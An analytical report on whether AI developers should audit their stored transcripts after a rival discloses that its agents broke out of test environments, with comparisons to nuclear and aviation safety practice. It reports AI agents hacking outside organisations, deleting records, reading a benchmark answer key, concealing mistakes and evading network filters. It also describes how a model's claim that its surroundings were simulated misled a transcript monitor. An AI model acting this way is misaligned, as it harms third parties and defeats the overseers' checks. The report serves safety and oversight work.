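| 53 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users' images that its agents leaked |

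The data volumes cannot be compared without knowing the average size of OpenAI's records. Fifty petabytes would hold 50 billion records averaging one megabyte, but only 500 million averaging 100 megabytes, which is close to the number in Anthropic's wide scan. Records could be that large if they include screenshots and copies of files.

A case under investigation is also only a possible incident. OpenAI may close many as harmless, or find that hundreds belong to one sustained episode. The number of notified organisations doesn't match the number of incidents either, since a single agent that posts on ten websites can add ten organisations to the total, while four separate runs against one company add only one. Anthropic's count of four break-ins excludes the milder cases in its October report, whereas OpenAI asked a broader question, so its totals may include such cases. Still, the figures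 suggest that OpenAI had a great deal left to examine in early October, and that its earlier disclosures were far from complete.

### What a search that finds nothing can establish

Most developers that search their records will probably hope to report that they found nothing. Such a report is more reassuring if they examined many runs and searched them well.

Suppose a company examines n runs. Each has the same probability r of containing an incident, independently of the others, and the search recognises an incident with probability s. The chance that the search finds nothing is then

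(1 − rs)^n

The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is the value of r that makes this chance equal to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the company would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one incident. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and rs is very small, the bound works out at approximately

r = 3 / (n × s)

If a company examined 141,006 runs, as Anthropic did in July, but found no incidents, the upper bound on its incident rate would be 2.1 per 100,000 runs with perfect sensitivity and 2.8 with a sensitivity of 0.75. In an archive of that size, these rates amount to about three and four incidents, respectively. A company could therefore have had several break-ins and, with a little bad luck, still report finding none.

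A sensitivity of 0.75 is not especially pessimistic. If a search has three stages, say a keyword filter, an AI reviewer and a human reader, and each stage passes on 90% of the incidents that reach it, the search finds only 73% of all incidents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

#### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation applies only to runs like the ones the company examined. If Anthropic had found nothing in its July list, the formula would not have applied to the set containing the January incident. An overlooked group of runs can have a much higher failure rate than the rest, particularly if it was overlooked because nobody knew those machines were online.

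Independence between runs is also a poor assumption. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's break-ins came from the same evaluation and attacked the same organisation. When a faulty scenario causes an incident, running other scenarios thousands of times reveals little about it. Suppose the 141,006 runs came from 1,000 scenarios, and a faulty scenario produced an incident every time. The company would in effect have 1,000 independent checks. If its search caught every incident, its upper bound would be three faulty scenarios per 1,000, which is more useful and much less reassuring than 2.1 per 100,000 runs.

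The upper bound also depends on which transcripts a company counts in n. Counting all 481 million would give a bound of 0.6 incidents per 100 million, assuming perfect sensitivity. But if most of those transcripts come from settings where the model had no route to an outside system, they could not have contained a break-in, and including them lowers the bound without reducing the risk. The relevant n is the number of runs in which the incident was possible, and a company that reports finding no incidents should explain how it arrived at that number.

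Finally, the formula assumes that reviewers do not wrongly clear a real incident that the search flagged, unless s allows for that mistake. Anthropic's experience with its training environments suggests that s should.

### When AI models do the reviewing

At this scale, s depends largely on AI reviewers. Hjalmar Wijk of METR found that the AI agents that read OpenAI's transcripts were too credulous. Credulity is especially a problem in an audit, because a model that has reasoned its way to an attack leaves a transcript full of arguments that the attack was acceptable.

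Anthropic observed the effect when it tested one of its monitors on the three break-ins from July. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour in stored transcripts. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only around 1% of Mythos 5's, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

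Removing the reasoning from every transcript would create a new blind spot. The monitor caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The commands and results alone did not trigger the monitor. A company would do better to run the search both with and without the reasoning and read every transcript flagged by either version, even though this means more false alarms.

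Context can mislead a reviewer even when it contains no explicit excuse. When the separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the incident's outputs one at a time, they judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised this in only three cases. Reading outputs one at a time might therefore work well as a first pass, but a reviewer that sees only single outputs cannot follow an attack that develops over hundreds of steps.

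A reviewer can easily achieve high sensitivity by flagging almost everything. Anthropic's filters against hacking requests would have blocked all three incidents, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done much, because the instructions described an attack. They would presumably also trigger on a hacking test that stayed within its limits, so they are of little use for finding the few that exceeded them.

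These results come from one monitor and three incidents, and the monitor was not the two-stage scan that Anthropic used for its wide search. That scan recognised all four known incidents, including the Mythos 5 case, but a scan with a sensitivity of only 47% would also do so about one time in twenty. At that sensitivity, the upper bound for a clean search of 141,006 runs would rise from 2.1 to 4.5 per 100,000. The known incidents may also have been easier to recognise than any that remain, since Anthropic had already found them.

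Having people check a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not rule out a large number of missed incidents. If they read 300 and found no incidents, the same formula would give an upper bound of 1% on the share containing one, even assuming that they never missed any. That would be up to 4.7 million of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside.

A company can learn more by planting transcripts of known or staged incidents in the archive, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they find. The planted cases should vary in how obvious they are, and some should contain a model's confident explanation that nothing is real. Anthropic has done a limited version of this by testing its monitors on its first three incidents. It also simulated parts of the attack on Hugging Face to see whether its models would behave as OpenAI's had. None of its production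 models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Transcripts of those runs could serve as planted cases.

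## How other industries respond to one operator's failure

Anthropic decided for itself how widely to search its records. By contrast, after a significant failure at a US nuclear plant, the operator must work out how far the problem extends, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review its findings. Aviation regulators can go further and order checks at companies where nothing has gone wrong.

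### Extent of condition and extent of cause

After a failure, the nuclear industry assesses both the extent of condition and the extent of cause. The extent of condition is how widely the same fault exists elsewhere. If a valve has failed, the operator checks other equipment for the same failure. The extent of cause is how widely whatever produced the fault may also have produced different faults, perhaps in another department.

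The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), a manual for inspectors, gives an example in which workers had misaligned a safety injection system, which pumps emergency cooling water into a reactor. The plant's fire-protection staff realised that their own systems were tagged and aligned by the same method, so the same causes could affect them. A search for other misaligned injection systems would not have covered the fire-protection systems. The staff recommended a new procedure and formal training for their department.

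Answering the second question depends on identifying the cause correctly. Under the NRC's criteria, a problem would not have occurred without its root cause, and the operator can realistically correct that cause to prevent a recurrence. A lightning strike therefore can't be a root cause, but a failure to plan for lightning can. The manual warns against defining the scope too narrowly and against mistaking an intermediate cause for the root cause.

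In these terms, Anthropic's July search for leaks from sealed test environments was an extent-of-condition review. The scope of an extent-of-cause review would have depended on which of Anthropic's explanations it used. If the cause was that nobody had checked the vendor's network settings, the review would have needed to look for other things testers had assumed without checking. If the models' recklessness was also a cause, as Anthropic concluded in September, it would have needed to include ordinary web tasks, like the one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the police.

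Inspectors examine an operator's answer more closely when the failure was more serious. For less serious problems, they challenge the operator's analysis but don't have to do their own. For more serious ones, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021) requires them to assess both extents independently, by sampling enough of the operator's work to judge whether it was thorough.

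An operator also gets some credit for finding a problem itself. A "white" finding, the second-lowest of four levels of seriousness, normally leads to a supplemental inspection, but if the operator identified the problem, the NRC follows up through its routine annual samples instead.

### The 737 MAX 9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed through about 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board found in its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing workers had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets. They made no record of removing the bolts, and somebody later closed the plug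 without them and without an inspector checking it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew little of this when it acted the next day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2024) prohibited flights by MAX 9s with such plugs until operators had inspected the planes and corrected any faults. The FAA's stated reason was that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". It did not need to show that another airline had made a mistake, or even know why the first plug had come off.

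The order affected 171 aircraft. The FAA expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, according to AviationPros' *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s*, but the airlines first needed approved instructions, which Boeing had to develop with the agency. The airlines had inspected all but four aircraft by 31 January. Two were in heavy maintenance and were inspected in February. Another was the accident aircraft, which still lacked a new left plug. The last was an executive jet whose status remained unknown because sanctions prevented contact with its operator.

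Early news suggested that the fault was common, but the faults found on other aircraft varied. Rush and Koenig (2024) reported that United Airlines found loose bolts and other "installation issues" on some of its aircraft within three days of the accident. Alaska Airlines also found loose hardware, according to DW's *United finds loose bolts on plane panels in 737 Max probe* (2024). The Air Current's *United finds loose bolts on plug doors during 737 Max 9 inspections* describes five United aircraft with faults in different places. On one, the bolts fixing the plug's lower hinge were not fully seated; these are separate from the four bolts that were missing in the accident.

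The NTSB reports that every inspected aircraft had all four of those bolts in place. The airlines therefore found poor workmanship on other aircraft, but no repeat of the fault that caused the accident. Both results are useful, and the second is unusually firm because the airlines checked almost the entire fleet rather than a sample.

The FAA then extended the check to an older model, the 737-900ER, whose plug has an identical design, but this time it only encouraged operators to inspect. The FAA's *Boeing 737-900ER Mid-Cabin Door Plug Inspection* (2024) reported that some operators had already inspected theirs on their own initiative and had "noted findings with bolts", without specifying what was wrong. According to the NTSB, every 737-900ER in service was old enough that routine maintenance should already have included opening and inspecting the plugs at least once.

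Checking bolts could show which other aircraft had the same fault, but the cause lay in Boeing's factory. The company's instructions for removing parts had had compliance problems for at least ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing and the FAA dealt with 16 regulatory compliance issues involving those instructions, nine of which Boeing disclosed voluntarily, but the corrective actions didn't work. After the accident, the FAA audited the 737 production line and found further problems in manufacturing control and in the handling and storage of parts. Airlines couldn't have discovered these problems by inspecting their own aircraft.

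### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Boric acid, which is dissolved in the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked out and corroded the lid. The cavity extended through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless-steel liner, which held even though it was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure.

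The staff had been looking for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor head, because in the spring of 2001 the Oconee plant had found cracks running around several of its own. A crack of this kind can eventually cause a nozzle to break off. The NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their nozzles and recommended that the most susceptible plants inspect them by the end of the year. By the end of November, operators had found nozzle cracks at every reactor from the same manufacturer except Davis-Besse, which had not yet carried out the inspection, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

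Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, then allowed it to run until 16 February with extra precautions. The inspection found cracked nozzles, as expected. During the repairs one nozzle tipped sideways. Workers investigated and, partly by luck, found the cavity, a worse fault than the known one they had been searching for.

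#### What the regulator asked of similar plants

On 18 March, less than two weeks after the discovery, the NRC sent a bulletin about the corrosion to operators of the 69 pressurized-water reactors then in operation, the type used at Davis-Besse (NRC, 2002). Operators of boiling-water reactors, the other main US type, received a copy for information only (NRC, 2002).

Within 15 days, operators had to describe their inspections of the reactor head, any acid deposits or damage they had found, and their plans for future inspections. They also had to explain why they believed the plant met the rules. An operator who could not support that conclusion had to discuss plans to shut down. Within 60 days, operators had to send a second reply covering the rest of the system that contains the cooling water. They also had to report the results of the next head inspection within 30 days of restarting the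 reactor.

The NRC required replies under oath or affirmation and could use them to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It estimated that preparing a reply would take 135 hours on average.

Some of the questions would also be useful in an audit of AI transcripts. The NRC asked when the operator had last examined the entire head down to the bare metal, which concerns coverage. It also asked whether the inspection method could have detected a hidden cavity, which concerns sensitivity. A plant that reported only that it had seen no corrosion would not have answered either question.

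All the plants except Davis-Besse sent their 15-day replies. The NRC found none with conditions like those that had led to the cavity. It had no concerns about 49 plants and ranked the other 19 by priority for further questions. Because the root cause was still uncertain, it sorted them by how easily a reviewer could justify letting each plant keep running.

These results came mainly from what operators had written about their own plants. In February 2003, the agency required specific inspections of reactor heads after becoming concerned that visual checks were inadequate. It also learned from the operators' fuller answers that many operators examined the bottom of the reactor vessel without removing the insulation. An operator doing this could miss a small leak there and truthfully report that it had found nothing.

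In April 2003, inspectors at the South Texas Project plant found white residue around two of the 58 tubes that enter the bottom of the reactor vessel. They collected only about 150 milligrams from one tube and three from the other, and tests confirmed that it came from the reactor's cooling water. The NRC (2003) concluded that inspections at many other plants would probably have missed such a leak. The residue was on average between three and five years old, but an inspection the previous November had found none. The NRC therefore warned that a single clean inspection might not be enough.

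#### A warning that others had already given

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse had been preventable. Nozzle cracks had appeared at the French plant Bugey in 1991, and plants had reported corrosion from leaking cooling water for more than 30 years. In 1993, the industry and the NRC considered whether a leaking nozzle could cause extensive corrosion of the head, but judged it unlikely because they expected someone to notice the leak first.

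The NRC said it had accepted the industry's position without independently checking several important assumptions. Some of its staff knew of tests in which leaking boric acid corroded steel at up to four inches a year, but the results were not widely known within the agency. The industry and its regulator had both received information years before the accident, but neither had followed it up properly. Publishing an incident does little good unless someone at each organization that learns of it is responsible for checking whether it could happen there.

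### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Inspections can't detect a pilot's near miss that nobody recorded. Since 1976, US aviation has collected reports of such events through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA funds. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and others involved in aviation can report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes.

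The choice of NASA matters because the agency does not license or punish the people who report. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the database. They date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it to the reporter as proof of filing.

An FAA regulation also forbids the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have filed a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years.

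When a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. It also publishes lessons from recent reports in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, and maintains a searchable public database, so an airline can learn from another airline's near miss without knowing which airline it was. But readers can't tell how common a hazard is from the number of reports, because reporting is voluntary and NASA generally does not verify each account.

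Singapore has cited aviation as a model for sharing AI incidents, but aviation's protections for people who report incidents would need adapting. NASA's reporting system mainly protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas an AI developer may be more worried about lawsuits and its reputation. An AI incident is also hard to anonymise when only a handful of companies could have caused it. The system might work better for individual engineers, such as one who dismissed a warning at a developer or left a test machine online at a vendor.

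### Studies of learning from failure

Researchers have used long industry records to test whether companies improve after their own failures or those of other companies. Four studies are especially relevant, although only some directly measure whether companies learn from one another.

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*, examined whether a US commercial bank's chance of survival depended on how many other banks had failed, or had nearly failed and recovered. They found evidence that banks learned from both. This supports sharing near misses as well as disasters, but survival is an indirect measure of learning. A bank may also do better after a rival's collapse because it gains the rival's customers, and a statistical model has to separate the two effects.

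*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* by Baum and Dahlin (2007) compares the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways learned more from their own experience when their accident rates were close to their targets, and more from the experience of others when their rates were well above or below those targets. A developer that considers its safety record normal may therefore pay less attention to a rival's incident. However, the researchers couldn't observe what managers were thinking, and inferred the companies' targets from past accident rates.

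Rocket launches have clearer outcomes. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, analysed the history of orbital launches and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. These findings concern the value of learning from failure more than whether it matters whose failure it was. A failed launch is also hard to overlook, whereas AI developers overlooked evidence of break-ins in their own records.

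The fourth study, *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004), examined car recalls in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced later involuntary recalls more than government-mandated ones did, which Haunschild and Rhee attribute partly to shallower learning when a company is forced to act. If the same is true of AI, developers may learn less from an audit that a regulator orders than from a voluntary one. But companies that recall cars voluntarily may have been more careful from the start. Early voluntary recalls also leave fewer cars for the government to recall later, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the cars had not improved.

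All four studies are observational, so they can't fully separate learning from the effects of better technology, changing rules or differences between companies. They also track performance over years, and none measures whether inspecting equipment after another company's failure finds existing faults, which is what the airlines and nuclear operators needed to know. The door plug and Davis-Besse cases are better evidence on that point, but they are only two cases, both famous, and such inspections rarely become famous when they find nothing.

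### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FAA could order its inspections quickly because aircraft of the same certified type have the same parts. It could count the affected aircraft and tell airlines which bolts to inspect. The closest equivalent in AI is the evaluation vendor that supplied the same faulty test to several developers. Each developer could ask a similarly precise question, such as whether the test machines had been online. There is no such list for a model's tendency to be reckless, because developers train their models differently and two models may respond differently to the same mistake.

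AI models and their test environments also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. A developer may have replaced a model by the time it finishes investigating an incident, and the new one may not behave the same way. The NRC assumes that an operator can correct a root cause and keep it corrected. An AI developer can permanently block a test machine's internet connection, but it can be much less sure that retraining has removed a dangerous behavior or that the next model won't have it. A clean audit of last year's transcripts is therefore weaker evidence of safety next year than a clean inspection of a bolt.

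Regulators' powers also differ. The FAA could ground aircraft, and the NRC could demand sworn answers from companies that needed its licence to operate. AI tests take place in private environments, and outsiders have mostly seen the records by invitation. A government without comparable powers could send AI developers the NRC's questions, but it would have to rely on their willingness to answer.

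The older industries also had decades of accident records and reasonably settled definitions of an accident, which the statistical studies needed. AI developers have reported incidents of this kind for only a few months, and companies still disagree about what to count. Even a long record did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, though, and developers have one advantage over the older industries. An inspector looking at a bolt sees only its present condition and may learn little about who last touched it, but a developer that has kept its transcripts can examine what its agents did months ago without taking its current models out of use.

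## Should one company's disclosure prompt audits at others?

The FAA could order checks on 171 aircraft after one accident because it knew that they all had the same part. A developer that reads about a rival's break-in usually doesn't know whether the two companies have anything relevant in common, and it must still decide whether to search its own records. The argument for searching has five premises:

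1. The disclosed failure probably has a cause that other developers share.
2. Those developers may have had the same failure without knowing it.
3. An audit of their records can find it.
4. Finding it late still prevents harm or helps the victims.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost, including the value of whatever else the staff could have done.

Of the five premises, only the one about a shared cause connects the audit to the rival's disclosure. The other four could all be true when no company has disclosed anything, and would then be reasons to audit regularly.

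### Whether the cause is shared

OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that fetched packages for their test machines. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. If Anthropic had searched only for the same flaw, it would have missed the four break-ins in its archive. The two companies' failures share a cause only if that cause is defined more broadly.

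| Description of the cause | What a rival would search for | Would this have found Anthropic's break-ins? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory had an unknown flaw | Tests that used Artifactory, and signs of the exploit | No |
| A test environment that staff believed was sealed had a route to the internet | Contact with outside addresses during tests meant to be offline | Yes, given a complete list of tests |
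| Agents pursue a task beyond its limits | Uninstructed actions in any setting | Yes, and also the false police tip and the visa applications |

One objection is that any two failures share a cause if the description is broad enough. "Developers do not watch their agents closely" fits most of the incidents of 2026, but an auditor couldn't use it to decide which records to open. A useful description identifies a set of records and a sign to look for in them. The description in the middle row does both, and is roughly what Anthropic used in July. The one in the last row is closer to the question OpenAI later asked, and leads to a far larger search.

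Part of the cause at OpenAI may also have been specific to the company. According to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working alone, so a search for hidden message boards would have missed them, as would a search for the Artifactory flaw.

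Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, warns against treating the summer's cases as one escape repeated at several laboratories. He separates failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and benchmark integrity, and agrees with Lowenstein Sandler that they need different remedies. This is good advice for repairs, but a company deciding where to search doesn't yet know which failures, if any, it will find, so it can reasonably start with a broader description of the problem than it will later need for repairs.

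### What four disclosures from one vendor's customers add

The break-ins announced by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in Irregular's tests. For a developer that uses other vendors, the four announcements are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence that its own tests are at risk than to four. The fourth announcement describes how Google's model behaved but gives almost no information about another vendor's network settings. The OECD's incident monitor similarly files the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases as a single event in *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026).

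Cases with no connection to Irregular are better evidence for a broad shared cause. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment. AISI had built its own simulated networks and opened the internet connection on purpose. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October came from a test by Trajectory Labs.

Robinson describes another case, involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, was running it on a set of AISI's hacking tasks. The firm's network rules blocked most of the internet but allowed GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the test machines could maintain their software. The model found the benchmark's files on GitHub, copied them and read the answer key. The case shows another tester misjudging what an agent could reach through a connection that looked harmless. It is weak evidence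 about break-ins, because the model did not break out of anything or attack anyone.

These cases involve different organisations, networks and mistakes, but they are not fully independent. Developers train their models in similar ways, and the models may all have learned to look for a way round an obstacle. If so, the cases would provide fewer independent confirmations, but they would also have a shared cause that a developer couldn't escape by changing vendors. The evidence that the cases share a cause is therefore fairly good for this broad tendency and poor for any particular technical fault.

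### Whether a rival would already know

Of the four companies affected by Irregular's error, only Anthropic is known to have found its cases by searching its own records. Irregular informed the other three. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' wider activity on 28 July, but it apparently had not found the break-in that Irregular told it about the next day.

There is also little sign that Anthropic would have found its cases without OpenAI's disclosure. In their August letter, Casar and his colleagues asked Anthropic whether it had learned of the incidents only through the review that followed that disclosure. Casar later wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told Reuters it had real-time monitoring but had not used it "for this threat surface", because of a misunderstanding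 with a partner. Anthropic was therefore wrong both about whether the machines were offline and about whether anyone was monitoring them.

A sceptic could answer that the known cases come from companies that had something to report. After Anthropic's announcement, Lowenstein Sandler similarly wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". More cases have appeared since, but nobody has checked the archives of a random sample of developers.

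#### Developers that have reported nothing

xAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have said publicly whether they searched their records after July. Each may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or not searched at all. These possibilities have very different implications for the public, and silence doesn't distinguish between them.

A company that has disclosed no incident may still have had one. In August, Google had no publicly known incident, but The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) later reported that Irregular had already told Google about Gemini's break-ins by then. Other silent companies may have nothing to disclose, perhaps because they run few hacking tests or none with outside vendors.

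Some developers would also miss much of the relevant activity if they audited only their own archives. Moonshot AI, for example, releases Kimi K3's weights, so other organisations can run the model on their own machines. Frontier Security had the transcripts of the answer-key case because it ran the test. Moonshot, if asked, might have truthfully said that it knew of no such case.

The premise is only that a rival may have an undiscovered failure, so it holds despite these gaps. How much to spend on an audit depends partly on how likely such a failure is, and the evidence does not support a precise estimate.

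### Whether an audit finds anything in time to help

Audits can find failures of this kind. Anthropic found its first three incidents in two days, and OpenAI's wider review found the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Audits can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, but an imperfect search is still useful if the company states the search's limits. It is harder to say what anyone gains from learning about a break-in months later.

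Finding the transcript after an attack does not restore deleted records or make copied data secret again. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the company it attacked.

But victims can still protect themselves against the next intruder. The models in Anthropic's first three cases got in by basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Criminals could use the same openings as long as the owners didn't know about them. After Anthropic told two of the organisations, they began working with it on repairs.

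Agents may also leave things behind that someone has to remove. After its own incident, AISI worked with GitHub to take down what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI did this within about a week, but a false account or an exposed access token left in place for several months could have caused further trouble.

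Audits may most benefit organisations that no agent has attacked yet. Irregular's tests had been reaching the internet since at least January, and stopped only after Anthropic's search in July. Every further run on those machines could have harmed another organisation. An audit therefore prevents more harm when the fault is still present than when the company has already replaced the test environment for other reasons.

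### When an audit is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a company has an undiscovered incident of the kind in question, s the chance that an audit finds it, H the harm that finding it would avoid, and C the cost. The audit is worthwhile if

p × s × H > C

Here s must allow for both coverage and sensitivity. An audit that examines 80% of the relevant records and recognises 94% of the incidents in them has an s of about 0.75. H includes only harm that the company can still prevent, so the deleted records don't count. C is what the staff time and computing power would be worth in their best alternative use.

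As an invented example, suppose H is ten times C and s is 0.75. The audit is then worthwhile if p exceeds 1 / (0.75 × 10), or about 0.13. A company that puts p at 0.10 should not audit, because it would spend C to avoid an expected harm of 0.75C.

Now suppose a rival discloses an incident. If incidents at the two companies share a cause, the rival is more likely to disclose one when the first company has one too. Suppose the chance of a disclosure is 40% if the first company has an undiscovered incident and 10% if it has none. Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 have an undiscovered incident, and 40 of them will see a rival disclose one. The other 900 have no incident, and 90 of them will see a rival disclose one. So 40 of the 130 companies that see a disclosure have an incident themselves. For the company in the example, p has risen from 0.10 to 0.31, and the expected benefit of an audit is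 now about 2.3 times its cost.

| Likelihood of the disclosure if the company has an incident, compared with if it has none | p after the disclosure | Expected benefit of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| The same (no shared cause) | 0.10 | 0.75C |
| Twice as likely | 0.18 | 1.4C |
| Four times as likely | 0.31 | 2.3C |

If the causes are unrelated, p remains at 0.10 and the disclosure gives the company no new reason to audit. To change the decision in this example, the disclosure must be about 1.4 times as likely if the company has the problem as if it doesn't, so even a moderately shared cause is enough. The company may also be unsure whether the cause is shared. If p is 0.31 with a shared cause and 0.10 without one, an audit is worthwhile once the chance of a shared cause exceeds about one in six. The argument's first premise, that the cause is probably shared, is therefore stronger than it needs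 to be.

That result depends on the company's initial estimate of p being close to the threshold. If the estimate were 0.02, the same disclosure would raise it only to about 0.08, and the audit would still not be worth doing. A developer that never gives its agents hacking tasks or internet access could reasonably decide not to search.

The calculation also shows why it matters to count the four announcements from Irregular's customers as one piece of evidence. A developer with a different vendor might judge each announcement to be four times as likely if the developer had also had an incident. Treating the announcements as independent would raise p from 0.10 to 0.97, while treating them as one piece of evidence would raise it to 0.31. If the developer counted the Hugging Face break-in as a second, independent piece of equal strength, p would be 0.64.

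#### Cost and the best alternative

The time an audit takes depends on the scope of the search, from days for Anthropic's first pass to months for OpenAI's review. Most of the tens of thousands of cases under investigation in late September were not known to have caused tangible harm, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), which follows the Axios report. Investigators have to look at many harmless cases to find a few serious ones, which takes time away from other work.

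Instead of auditing, a company could work on preventing incidents. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Michigan Public that such incidents are preventable with "oversight and foresight". He said that if OpenAI expected its agent to be powerful, it could have asked the agent to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before putting it inside. If securing next month's tests were worth three times the value assumed above for C, the threshold would rise to 0.40, and a company with a p of 0.31 should secure its tests first.

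A company can often avoid this choice by starting small. A narrow search that costs a tenth as much and finds half of the incidents is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.02. It could begin with the outside addresses contacted by tests that were supposed to be offline, which staff also need to know to secure the next tests. If the search finds something, p for other kinds of incident goes up and a wider search becomes easier to justify.

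### Would continuous monitoring make audits unnecessary?

In its July post, Anthropic twice encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, but it set no scope or deadline and did not ask them to publish their findings. Some critics thought it scandalous that such a review was needed at all. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that the companies' accounts suggested "they weren't even looking". Lowenstein Sandler also criticized storing logs that no one queries, calling them "archaeology".

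The evidence supports the critics on timing. AISI's security monitoring caught its agents after three days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident. When Anthropic replayed its first three incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate tool that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's commercial products would have stopped two of the three.

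However, detection is of limited use if nobody can stop the agent. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got round its network filters during training and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An audit would have been even slower, so this is a reason to improve the shutdown rather than to prefer audits.

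A better defence of audits is that monitoring covers only the runs and behaviours a company has connected it to. Anthropic had live monitoring in July but wasn't using it where the break-ins happened, and it discovered that gap by searching old records. A monitor installed in August can't detect a break-in from April unless the company also runs it over the April transcripts, which amounts to an audit. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*.

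As monitoring improves, audits should become rarer and smaller. A rival's disclosure would still be a good reason for a company to check whether its own monitors would have caught the same behaviour, and to run them on any records from before they were installed.

### Chasing the last failure

Companies that react to each disclosure may look for repeats of the last incident while a different kind happens elsewhere. After July, the obvious place to look was hacking tests that should have been offline, but later cases occurred in ordinary web tasks, training runs and an alignment evaluation. In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents from the previous six months. Scripps News reports that they included models concealing mistakes, inventing a citation, seeking credentials without authorisation and communicating between environments that were meant to be separate. A search for outside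 internet addresses would miss problems such as an invented citation.

A company can guard against this by reserving part of every audit for records unrelated to the disclosed case. It can also use a rival's incident to test its current models, which may reveal a shared tendency even if the archive contains no example of it. Anthropic built several such tests from its own and other companies' incidents. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Across these tests, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 engaged in the tested behaviours about 30% of the time.

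Those rates come from simulations, and the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But unlike an archive, the tests can show what a model might do under conditions it has not yet encountered, including conditions that have so far arisen only at another company.

### False reassurance

An audit can do harm if people believe a clean result too readily. If Anthropic had assured Casar in August that its first three break-ins were the only ones, it would have been wrong.

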